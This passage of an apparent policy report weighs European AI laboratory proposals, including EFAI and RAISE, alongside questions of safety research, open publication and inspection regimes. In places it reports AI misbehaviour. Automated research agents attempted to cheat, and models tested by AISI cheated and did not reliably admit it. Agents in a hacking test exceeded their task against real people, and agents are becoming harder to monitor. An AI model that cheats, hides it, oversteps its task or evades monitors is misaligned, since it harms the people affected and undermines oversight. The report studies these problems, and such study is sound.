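The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is the EU's most direct attempt to get a frontier model built. Entrants to the competition had to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters (weights), and the single winner would receive up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian AI company Domyn.

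A rough calculation shows how far the prize would go. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a short piece of text) the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. An H100, the standard Nvidia training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so training the model in a year would take about 1,900 of them. A model that used only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, would need considerably fewer chips.

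In 2024, 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's chips was about 800. Europe has built bigger machines since then, and if the network now had 100,000 chips, the prize would be the use of 2,500. EUROPA could then train its model once, with a little computing time left for experiments. The total computation would be in the same range as the 10^25 operations that Juijn and colleagues gave for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Better methods should make EUROPA's model much more capable than GPT-4, but few people would now consider a training run of that size to be at the frontier.

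The challenge is also a one-off, so EUROPA's partners will need another source of chips when the year ends. CERN's members, by contrast, pay every year and keep what they build.

### The Frontier AI Initiative becomes EFAI

France, Germany and the Commission came closer to a real laboratory with the Frontier AI Initiative. They promised the "best funded non-profit" of its kind in the world, which would "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". The models were to be more capable and more reliable, as well as "more aligned with our values, more complementary to humans' skills". Two of these four qualities, reliability and alignment with values, relate to safety, but both are vague enough to cover ordinary chatbot improvements such as fewer mistakes and better Polish.

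The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan as the part missing from the EU's programmes. The gigafactories would supply computing power, a separate strategy would open up data for training, and the laboratory would do sensitive work that should not be spread across universities. Because the laboratory would make no profit, it could try unusual methods without having to release a product every few months. Private companies would take over ideas once they were ready for the market.

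The Centre attached five conditions. The founders needed to define the mission more precisely, as developing AI that people can interpret and control and that does not break down under stress. They also needed fair rules for sharing chips and data, strong protection against theft, a leader respected by both scientists and politicians, and a board that could make decisions without unanimous agreement. The Centre suggested Britain's AI Safety Institute as a partial model for the leadership, because Matt Clifford had set it up quickly with strong political backing.

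The laboratory was supposed to start in the first quarter of 2026, but in February its planners had not yet settled its funding, location or leadership, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. They were considering reinforcement learning, agents that carry out tasks by themselves, robots and other "physical AI", and world models, which predict how an environment will change. None of these early priorities is a safety topic, and more capable agents are one of safety researchers' concerns.

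On 2 December 2026 the Commission and seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which appears to be the same project under a new name. It will begin with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, part of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, an American chipmaker.

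The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. One gigafactory could supply a year's allocation in six weeks. If EFAI used a year's allocation for one training run on chips like the H100, it would reach about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, six times the Grand Challenge model's total. Reaching 10^27, the level at which Forethought's proposed treaty would require approval, would take seven years of such allocations, or less time with newer chips.

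If the €1 billion has to last five years, EFAI will have about €200 million a year. That would pay for 500 people at an average cost of €400,000 each, with nothing left for equipment. The annual budget is large for a European research institute, but it is about a fiftieth of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted to spend each year, not counting the chip time. Juijn and colleagues reported that frontier companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares, so EFAI will have to attract people with something other than pay.

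More than 13 per cent of AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe leave for the United States. A laboratory that offered a decent salary, a large computer and freedom to publish might keep a few of them at home, which is one of EFAI's main purposes. The Élysée introduced EFAI as a way to keep AI talent in Europe, produce breakthroughs "based on open science" and lead to new technology companies. Safety was not among these initial aims. The promise of open science is also hard to reconcile with the Centre's wish for a place to do secret and dual-use work.

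EFAI should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, about a year later than planned, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The governments have not yet decided exactly what each will contribute, Paperjam's *IA* reported from Luxembourg. Speaking about the wider effort as the Paris meetings closed, President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Supporters of MAGIC, by contrast, wanted a shared laboratory to prevent such a race.

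### What scientists received

The general research cooperative has received much less money. RAISE, the Commission's virtual institute for AI in science, started with €107 million from the EU's research budget, according to Digital Watch's *EU invests €107 million in RAISE for AI in science*. That is about a tenth of EFAI's initial funding. RAISE is meant to help scientists apply AI to problems such as cancer treatment, climate change and predicting natural disasters.

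In October 2026 the Commission began asking companies and foundations to add to this funding in kind. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and three others made the first pledges. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that donors can offer chips, software, data, training or access to advanced models. Donors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. The gifts will help researchers who need a good model now, but they do little to reduce public science's dependence on a few companies for its tools, which was the complaint that started the campaign for a cooperative.

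### How close these programmes come to CERN

CAIRNE identified six attributes of CERN: a treaty, public money and independence, scientific and political delegates from each state, stable long-term funding, a single site, and a flow of visiting scientists. The table lists the clearest departures from them. It also includes the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint for comparison, although nobody has funded that plan.

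| Programme | Safety among its main aims | CAIRNE's attributes it clearly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Centre's blueprint | One research area in four, and part of the mission | Treaty; purely public money |
| AI gigafactories | None; the aims are computing power and less dependence on America | Treaty; purely public money; single site |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | None; the main conditions concern size and computing power | Treaty; independence from companies; state delegates; long-term funding |
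| EFAI | Two of four qualities in the original plan; none of the opening aims at its launch | Treaty; purely public money; funding beyond five years |
| RAISE | Not among its best-known uses, which are in medicine and climate science | Treaty; independence from the Commission; single site |

None of them has a treaty of its own. EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that the EU created to speed up projects involving several member states, according to the OECD's entry on the *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025). The Commission has promised to approve it quickly. The seven governments could hardly have negotiated and ratified a treaty in time to open the laboratory in 2027, though CAIRNE would object that under this arrangement the laboratory owes its existence to the Commission.

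EFAI is nevertheless the nearest thing to CERN that the EU has produced. A group of willing countries founded it, as CAIRNE recommended, and it is meant to have its own researchers and programme. The larger difference is that governments pay for CERN, whereas most of EFAI's known cash comes from companies that have committed for five years. If the companies are disappointed with the results in 2031, the member states will have to replace their money or let the laboratory shrink.

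## Whether safety research can be separated from building stronger AI, and how open it can be

A shared laboratory needs tens of billions of euros only if it has to train frontier models. Supporters of a joint frontier laboratory think it does, because they doubt anyone can make the strongest AI safe without studying it. If they are right, a safety research laboratory must build such models or obtain them from companies. If researchers can do most of the work on small models, a much cheaper laboratory is enough, and it could publish more because small models are less dangerous.

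### One method, two uses

Some methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a model that merely continues a piece of text into an assistant that answers questions:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
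3. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed much of this method in 2017. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but people can often recognise the better of two answers. The method made models more polite and obedient, but also much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method, came out later that year and helped start the race that MAGIC's supporters wanted to stop.

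The method probably helped the smaller model use its existing knowledge better without making it more intelligent. But investors and customers pay for useful answers, however the model produces them, so a safety laboratory that published the next such method would improve every developer's product.

Weak-to-strong supervision, a newer line of research, has the same double character. It addresses the problem of how people could train an AI that is smarter than they are, using a weak model as the teacher and a stronger one as the student. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

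(student's score after learning from the weak teacher − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score after learning from correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student would score 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75 per cent has recovered three-quarters of the gap, for a score of 0.75. In the experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. This is alignment research, but success is measured by how well the student does its task. A company with no interest in safety would also want a high score, because it could then train good models on cheap, unreliable data.

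### Research that adds less capability

The usual reply is that a laboratory can choose its topics. Testing a model for deception does not make it more capable, and neither does studying how it works internally, at least not directly.

There is some evidence that safety research can be separated from building stronger AI, though people are bad at guessing which topics qualify. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the safety scores rise with capability. A company can therefore train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper found it hard to predict which benchmarks would avoid this problem, and recommended that each new one report its correlation with capability. But it also concluded that researchers can use measurement to separate safety from general capability, and cited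 methods that had made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

Greater capability can even lower a safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a benchmark may rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2, released in 2019, because GPT-2 was not capable of helping to design a weapon. A laboratory could use such measurements to favour work that improves safety without also making models more capable. It would have to keep checking, because developers can also use any good test as a training target.

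Safety research still needs strong models to study, even if it is separated from building stronger AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes the access that different kinds of safety research require more fully than Ho and colleagues do. The table adds a judgement about whether smaller or older models would be enough.

| Research | Access required | Would smaller or older models do? |
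|---|---|---|
| Developing tests | Sending questions to a model through an API | Usually, though judging a particular model requires that model |
| Alignment training | Changing the model's weights, perhaps through an API | Only if the methods carry over to larger models |
| Interpretability | The weights and the activity inside the model | For developing methods, often |
| Abilities that appear only in large models | The largest models, and enough chips to run them | No |

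In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that interpretability researchers lost little by lacking access to the largest models, because interpretability methods did not yet work on models that large. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI weakens this reason for staying with small models.

### What researchers have fixed in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best evidence that a safety laboratory could be cheap. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

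For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. The researchers held back another benchmark that the agents did not know about.

The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result their methods closed. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger.

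Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

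Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, plus the chips. Almost any university could afford that. But the agents ran on a model that only a leading company could have built. A safety laboratory that worked this way would have to rent such a model, which is far easier than training one or persuading a company to hand over the weights of its own.

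A laboratory that rents AI models may still fall behind the companies that build them. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe could require a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are too slow and scarce to do it alone. In that case, the laboratory's progress would depend on how good its models were at research, and companies could use unreleased models that the laboratory could not rent.

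The experiment also doesn't settle how far safety research overlaps with capability research. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at one of these, but not methods that made it better. The results therefore show that a failure can be fixed without damaging those abilities, but not that the fixes leave capability unchanged.

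All ten failures also had benchmarks, but Anthropic acknowledged that some failures may be too rare or too new to have one. For those, people would have to judge the agents' work themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could then persuade them that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the research agents were not trying to sabotage the work. In the August experiment, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

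Two attempts to apply such work to large commercial models had different results. Wen and colleagues had run their experiment on models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and they then tried one of the best methods from it on Claude Sonnet 4. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected that they had applied the method badly, but they also observed that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are working with.

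In a second, more successful attempt, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is good evidence that a weaker AI can help to align a stronger one, but Sonnet tried out its methods on the large model itself, so the result doesn't show that studying small models is enough. An outside laboratory could repeat the experiment only if a company gave it an unfinished frontier model.

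### What newer models have revealed

Some problems become visible only in the newest models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for, among other things, how easily a monitor could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

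A laboratory with access only to older models would have reached a more reassuring conclusion. It would also have struggled to test realistic defences, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. Researchers can foresee some of these problems, however. In May the institute had published a report on how AI oversight was likely to erode, but it needed the newest models to find out how quickly this was happening.

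AISI made these discoveries without training its own frontier model, so its results support the case for access to frontier models more than the case for building them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also supports Apollo Research's view that this access has to begin during development, because risks now emerge at that stage.

Some safety problems do not get worse as models become more capable. AISI also tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. All of them tried to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. But according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, more capable models were not consistently worse, and the institute thinks the cause is how developers train and align them. If so, researchers might be able to reproduce the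 problem cheaply in a small model. They would need to know how the companies train their models, which is a trade secret, so a laboratory should bargain for training details as well as weights.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test directly whether safety work needs frontier models. One team would develop safety methods using only small open models, then fix the methods so that nobody could adjust them later. Several companies would apply them to their newest models. A second team, with full access to those newest models, would develop its own methods for the same failures. The researchers would then compare three things:

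- how much of the safety gap each team closed, on benchmarks that neither had seen
- whether the improvement survived further reinforcement learning, which Anthropic said its August work had not tested
- how much general capability changed, counting gains as well as losses

If the first team did almost as well and the models' capabilities hardly changed, a cheap laboratory working on small models would be enough for failures of this kind. If that team's methods repeatedly failed on the newest models, as the one tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did, the laboratory would need access to frontier models. If the only methods that worked also made the models much more capable, the laboratory would contribute to the race to build stronger AI even if its mandate were limited to safety research.

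The existing results fall well short of this test. Even a model 4.7 times larger than one with 7 billion parameters has only about 33 billion, while the largest open models now have nearly 3 trillion, about 90 times as many. Until someone runs the experiment, the most reasonable conclusion is that a safety laboratory needs to use and examine frontier models but does not need to train them. It could do much of its work on small models and use frontier models only to check whether the results hold.

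### What a laboratory could safely publish

CERN's treaty requires it to publish its results, and a safety laboratory would usually want to do the same, because a safety method is useful only if developers know about it. Anthropic published the software behind its August experiment so that others could use it to align their own models. But publishing can also be dangerous, because a description of how AI agents evade a monitor helps both developers who want to build a better one and anyone who wants an agent to go unnoticed.

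Publishing a model's weights raises the risk further. In 2023, shortly after Meta released Llama 2, Seger and colleagues thought that open release had done much more good than harm up to then, but that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Training the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million by their estimate, while running it cost about $4 an hour. A criminal who downloads a model pays only to run it and can also remove its safeguards.

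LAION's case for "safety through transparency" relies on the record of open-source software, where a patch usually repairs a flaw completely and automatic updates deliver it. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, argued that AI is different because developers often cannot find the cause of a model's bad behaviour and their repairs tend to be partial. Many safety updates also remove abilities, so the people who most want to misuse a model have good reason not to install them. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable models would help attackers more than defenders.

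In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to publish a powerful model while holding back one of its dangerous skills. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on a test of exploiting real software flaws:

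| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen 57 points from one model to the next. The cuts prevented less than 10 points of that rise, or about a sixth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's general improvement to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Leaving out documents cannot solve this form of the dual-use problem, because a model that becomes much better at writing and repairing software probably also becomes better at breaking into it, even if nobody shows it how attackers work.

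Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own test it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model was already slightly better at this kind of hacking. Similarly, one factor Seger and colleagues considered was whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one determines what the rest are willing to release. Someone with enough chips could also train the missing skills back into Moonshot's model.

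A laboratory required to publish the weights of every model it trained would face this decision repeatedly. One that worked mainly with models of a few billion parameters could publish nearly all of them, which is another advantage of not having to build frontier models.

It would still need good security whenever it tested dangerous abilities. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. So even a laboratory that only borrows other developers' models needs some of the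 precautions MAGIC's designers had in mind, including control over its computers' internet access.

### Tiered access and where it fails

The common compromise is tiered access, in which people's access depends on their work and how far the laboratory trusts them. In a scheme built from Seger and colleagues' suggestions, anyone could read most findings and use the safer models. Approved researchers could alter a powerful model through a research API, without holding a copy of it. A few could download the weights after the laboratory checked their identity, funding and plans. Reddel and Pataki want a similar structure for a European laboratory, in which companies on the more open tier would turn basic research into applications in robotics, science and public services.

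Giving everyone access at the lowest tier is useful but limited. Seger and colleagues describe a trial in which OpenAI offered the public prizes for finding safety problems in ChatGPT. It drew more than 1,500 submissions, but they seemed to contain few problems that OpenAI's own testers had not already noticed. To gain much from outsiders, the laboratory would therefore have to admit a good number of them to the higher tiers.

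Each additional copy of the weights makes a leak more likely. Suppose every institution with a copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. With five institutions, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent, and with 50 it is almost 40 per cent. The laboratory could put a unique fingerprint in each copy, as Seger and colleagues suggest, but this would only help identify the source of a leak. A research API avoids extra copies, though it may not let researchers see or change enough of the model.

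Somebody must also decide who belongs in which tier. Seger and colleagues feared that companies with too many requests would favour researchers they already knew, or those likely to support their commercial interests. They proposed that a body representing several interests should decide instead, and an international laboratory could serve as one. It would be less likely to favour a single company, but its member states would probably compete to get their own scientists into the highest tier.

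Seger and colleagues describe a subtler failure, "independence by permissions", in which researchers are free to reach any conclusion but the developer decides what they can examine, and therefore which questions they can ask. Researchers may not even know what to request, because only the developer knows the model's unusual features. The evaluators who entered OpenAI in 2026 face a version of this problem. A laboratory could reduce it by requiring developers to list the models and records they hold, including those they refuse to share.

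Finally, the tiers go out of date. Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's hacking test might have seemed alarming in the summer of 2026, but by November anyone could download a successor that solved more than twice as many of the tasks. A skill that belongs on the highest tier today may be freely available within months, whatever the laboratory decides. The laboratory would have to review its restrictions often and use the delay they create to help others fix the weaknesses it had found.

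## Whether a shared laboratory helps without binding limits on other developers

A shared laboratory can hold back its own models and findings, but that does little good if other developers are free to release something just as dangerous. Supporters disagree about whether the laboratory also needs binding limits, meaning enforced rules that other developers must obey. MAGIC's designers thought it did, but most of the European plans would not restrict what companies build.

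The effect of a shared laboratory on risk depends on whether it is the only developer allowed to build frontier AI, competes with companies at the frontier, or trails behind them. As a rough illustration, suppose six companies are building frontier AI and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one company causes a catastrophe is 26.5 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶). The table shows how a shared laboratory might change that figure in each case.

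| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Six companies, each with a 5% risk | 26.5% |
| One laboratory replaces them, also with a 5% risk | 5% |
| A careful laboratory with a 1% risk joins the six | 27.2% |
| The careful laboratory joins, and the rivalry raises each company's risk to 6% | 31.7% |
| A trailing laboratory adds no risk, and its methods cut each company's risk to 4% | 21.7% |

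The percentages are invented, and real companies' risks are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and could make the same mistake. But the table shows that a laboratory's own caution matters much less than its effect on other developers.

### If no one else may build frontier AI

A monopoly produces by far the largest reduction in the table, even if the laboratory is no more careful than the companies it replaces. It would also end the race among the countries that obey the rule. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, had a similar arrangement in mind with the "Island model". In that model, a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility.

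Nearly all of this benefit comes from the rule that stops the other six developers. The laboratory makes the rule easier to accept by continuing to produce useful AI that a complete ban would deny people. If the rule fails, the laboratory becomes another developer competing with those six.

The rule would have to hold even if a member left. Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb after deciding to build one. The AI equivalent could be short, because the chips that run chatbots can also train models. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10^27 operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, takes about 29 million chip-days. A country that diverted a million H100s from ordinary commercial use could finish the run in 29 days, or sooner with newer chips, which would leave the other members less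 than a month to notice and respond.

MAGIC's original limit of 10^24 operations would be even harder to police, since 1,000 chips could reach it in the same 29 days, and 1,000 chips are much easier to hide than a million. Sastry and colleagues list some technical remedies. Manufacturers could physically limit how many chips can be networked together, so that chips sold for running models would be poor at training them. Alternatively, the hardware could require several parties to approve a large training run. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

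A joint frontier laboratory makes the most sense under such a rule. But governments that can stop everyone else from building frontier AI could also decide that nobody will build it for now, and set up a safety research laboratory in the meantime. This would avoid giving one institution control of the world's most capable AI. It would probably be harder to sustain, since members would be giving up valuable technology and getting only research in return.

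### If the laboratory competes at the frontier

Without binding limits, a well-funded joint laboratory would compete with companies for chips and researchers. In the table, a laboratory five times as careful as its rivals still increases the total risk slightly, because it adds a developer and removes none. It could offset this with a small reduction in each company's risk, from 5 per cent to about 4.8. But if competition from the laboratory made companies hurry, and their risk rose to 6 per cent, that increase would add several times more risk than the laboratory itself.

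A shared laboratory could influence companies by proving that a safer design works at full scale. A company can now tell regulators that a demanding safety standard is impossible to meet, and few outsiders know enough to disagree. That claim would be much less convincing if a public laboratory had built a competitive model to the same standard. This may be the best safety argument for a laboratory that competes with companies, though it would help mainly by making a later rule easier to pass.

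A shared laboratory that competes with other developers could also make binding limits on them harder to pass. Governments that had spent tens of billions of euros on it would have a stake in the race, and might oppose limits that also applied to their own laboratory. The laboratory could not easily set an example by pausing either, because it would not be far enough ahead to pause without falling behind.

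If other developers face no binding limits, governments need to justify a joint frontier laboratory mainly on grounds other than safety, such as cheaper models for its members or less dependence on America and China. Those may be good reasons, but governments should not count on the laboratory to slow anyone down.

### If the laboratory trails behind

A trailing laboratory would have little effect on the race, because companies rarely hurry to stay ahead of a competitor two years behind. It could still make AI safer if companies used its research. In the table, methods that cut each company's risk by a fifth reduce the total risk from 26.5 to 21.7 per cent. If only three of the six companies adopted them, the total would be about 24 per cent.

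Whether other developers would adopt the laboratory's safety methods depends largely on how the methods affect their products and release schedules. Developers voluntarily took up reinforcement learning from human feedback because it made their products more useful. They would probably also accept a method that made a model less deceptive without making it worse in other ways or delaying its release. They would be less likely to accept one that made models noticeably worse or delayed each release by six months, because a company that adopted it alone would lose customers to those that did not.

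A shared laboratory can help without binding limits on other developers, but mostly by finding safety measures that place little burden on them. That is a reasonable mandate for a safety research laboratory, which needs access to frontier models but does not need to own any, so being behind the leading developers is not a serious handicap. A general research cooperative can also work without binding limits, since a chemist, for example, can benefit from shared chips regardless of which developer leads.

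The least useful combination is a laboratory that trails the leading companies but still tries to build frontier models. It would spend most of its money reproducing abilities that companies already sell, when its safety researchers could have rented the companies' models or studied the best open ones for much less. The EU's new laboratory, EFAI, risks this outcome if it uses its limited chip time to try to catch up with the leading companies.

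### The argument that a CERN for AI is a distraction

In 2026 some advocates of a binding treaty argued that the idea of a CERN for AI was taking attention away from better ones. They think the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will, not of research. In their view, pausing AI development and merging the leading companies into one project would make people safer, but this is unlikely because the heads of the companies would resist and merging existing laboratories is much harder than creating a new institution. They think governments might fund a new laboratory instead, but it would start late and stay two or three generations of models behind. They argue that a centre that did only safety research would be no better, because nobody would have to follow its advice.

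These critics would start with red lines, things no developer may do whatever the benefit. Examples might include releasing a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or letting an AI system improve itself without human control. Governments would agree on the red lines in a treaty, then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to verify that countries and companies complied.

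The critics point out that red lines already have support. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks, unless reduced, would be intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development must not cross a red line. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all called for some form of international oversight.

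None of this has required anyone to give up much. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limits and can change them later. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter of September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not reached one. If the main obstacle is a lack of political will, a treaty would be at least as hard to achieve as a laboratory.

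The critics are right, though, that a treaty would require less of companies than a merger would. Companies could keep their staff, their models and most of their business, and give up only the most dangerous work. The critics are also right about a frontier laboratory that trails other developers. Their argument is weaker against a safety research laboratory, which could reduce the risk somewhat even if no developer had to follow its advice.

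### What inspectors could and could not do

An inspectorate would probably begin with chips. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes a body with access to parts of the chip supply chain. This body would know where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium, and could inspect them to check the chips inside.

Chips suit this kind of monitoring. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons:

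- A large training run is detectable, because it uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
- Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer.
- Inspectors can measure computing power and report it as a number.
- Only a few companies can carry out several steps in making the chips.

Red lines are harder to verify than a limit on compute. An inspector who counts the chips in a building learns roughly how large a model its owner could train, but not whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models might be dangerous despite using little compute. Inspectors enforcing red lines would therefore have to test models, and the methods for doing so are still immature.

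Older inspectorates have also struggled with governments that cheat. Inspectors are good at checking what a state has declared but less good at finding what it has not. Lawfare examined how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had handled Iran, Syria and Russia. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but UN and OPCW investigators later found that its government had used sarin in 2017. The OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but in March 2018 attackers used a nerve agent of Soviet design in the English city of Salisbury.

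Even when inspectors find something, governments have to decide what to do about it. Brundage concluded from the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme that an IAEA for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises over the technology. Such an agency could still be worth having, because countries that can see each other's largest data centres have less reason to assume the worst.

### Why an inspectorate might need a laboratory

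Supporters of a shared laboratory can answer that inspectors need technical knowledge, which a laboratory would give them. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the American government, made this argument about atomic energy in March 1946. It concluded that inspection alone could not control atomic energy, because talented scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen, and inspectors who did no research might fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. It recommended an international authority that would do its own research and run the dangerous parts of the industry.

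AI inspectors would probably need this knowledge even more, since there is no AI equivalent of weighing uranium. But they could get it by studying other people's models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Similarly, the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyses samples that inspectors bring back, and the agency does not build weapons to learn how they work. The need for expertise is a good argument for attaching a safety research laboratory to the inspectorate, but a poor one for a joint frontier laboratory.

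The other answer is that a joint project gives states a reason to accept limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, worked partly this way. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections, and the treaty recognised their right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. A joint AI laboratory could offer its models to countries that agreed not to train their own above the limit.

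This offer would attract countries that have no frontier developers, whose promises not to build frontier AI matter least at present. The United States and China already have what the laboratory would offer, so they would need a different reason to join, such as fear of each other or of the technology itself.

Nuclear history also undermines the critics' claim that institutions normally follow agreements. The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and by 1968 it had experience inspecting nuclear plants. An AI inspectorate, or a laboratory that trains inspectors, could also start before governments agree on what to ban.

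### Belfield's combined design

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and a lead author of Sastry and colleagues' paper, proposed building both a CERN for AI and an International AI Agency so that each would strengthen the other. The CERN for AI would train frontier models in one facility. Only countries that made verifiable safety commitments could import chips in bulk, and the agency would check those commitments and supervise how the laboratory shared its models. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $15,000 grant for the work in 2024.

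The plan does not rely on goodwill alone, because the agency would penalize staying out and the laboratory would reward joining. It also separates the developer from the inspector, unlike Miotti and Wasil's plan for MAGIC.

The penalty works only against countries that import their chips. It would not restrain the United States, whose companies design the best chips, unless the American government agreed to restrain itself. It would also lose effect as a country learned to make its own. Sastry and colleagues describe this as a general risk of compute controls, which give countries a motive to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

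China is already trying to develop its own advanced chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had meanwhile ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the threat of losing imports still has some force, but it weakens with time.

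The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute in Washington, argued that the United States should reject any deal that eased chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It considered a grand bargain to relax AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". Belfield's design would require a very similar bargain if China were to take part.

### Two precedents among rivals

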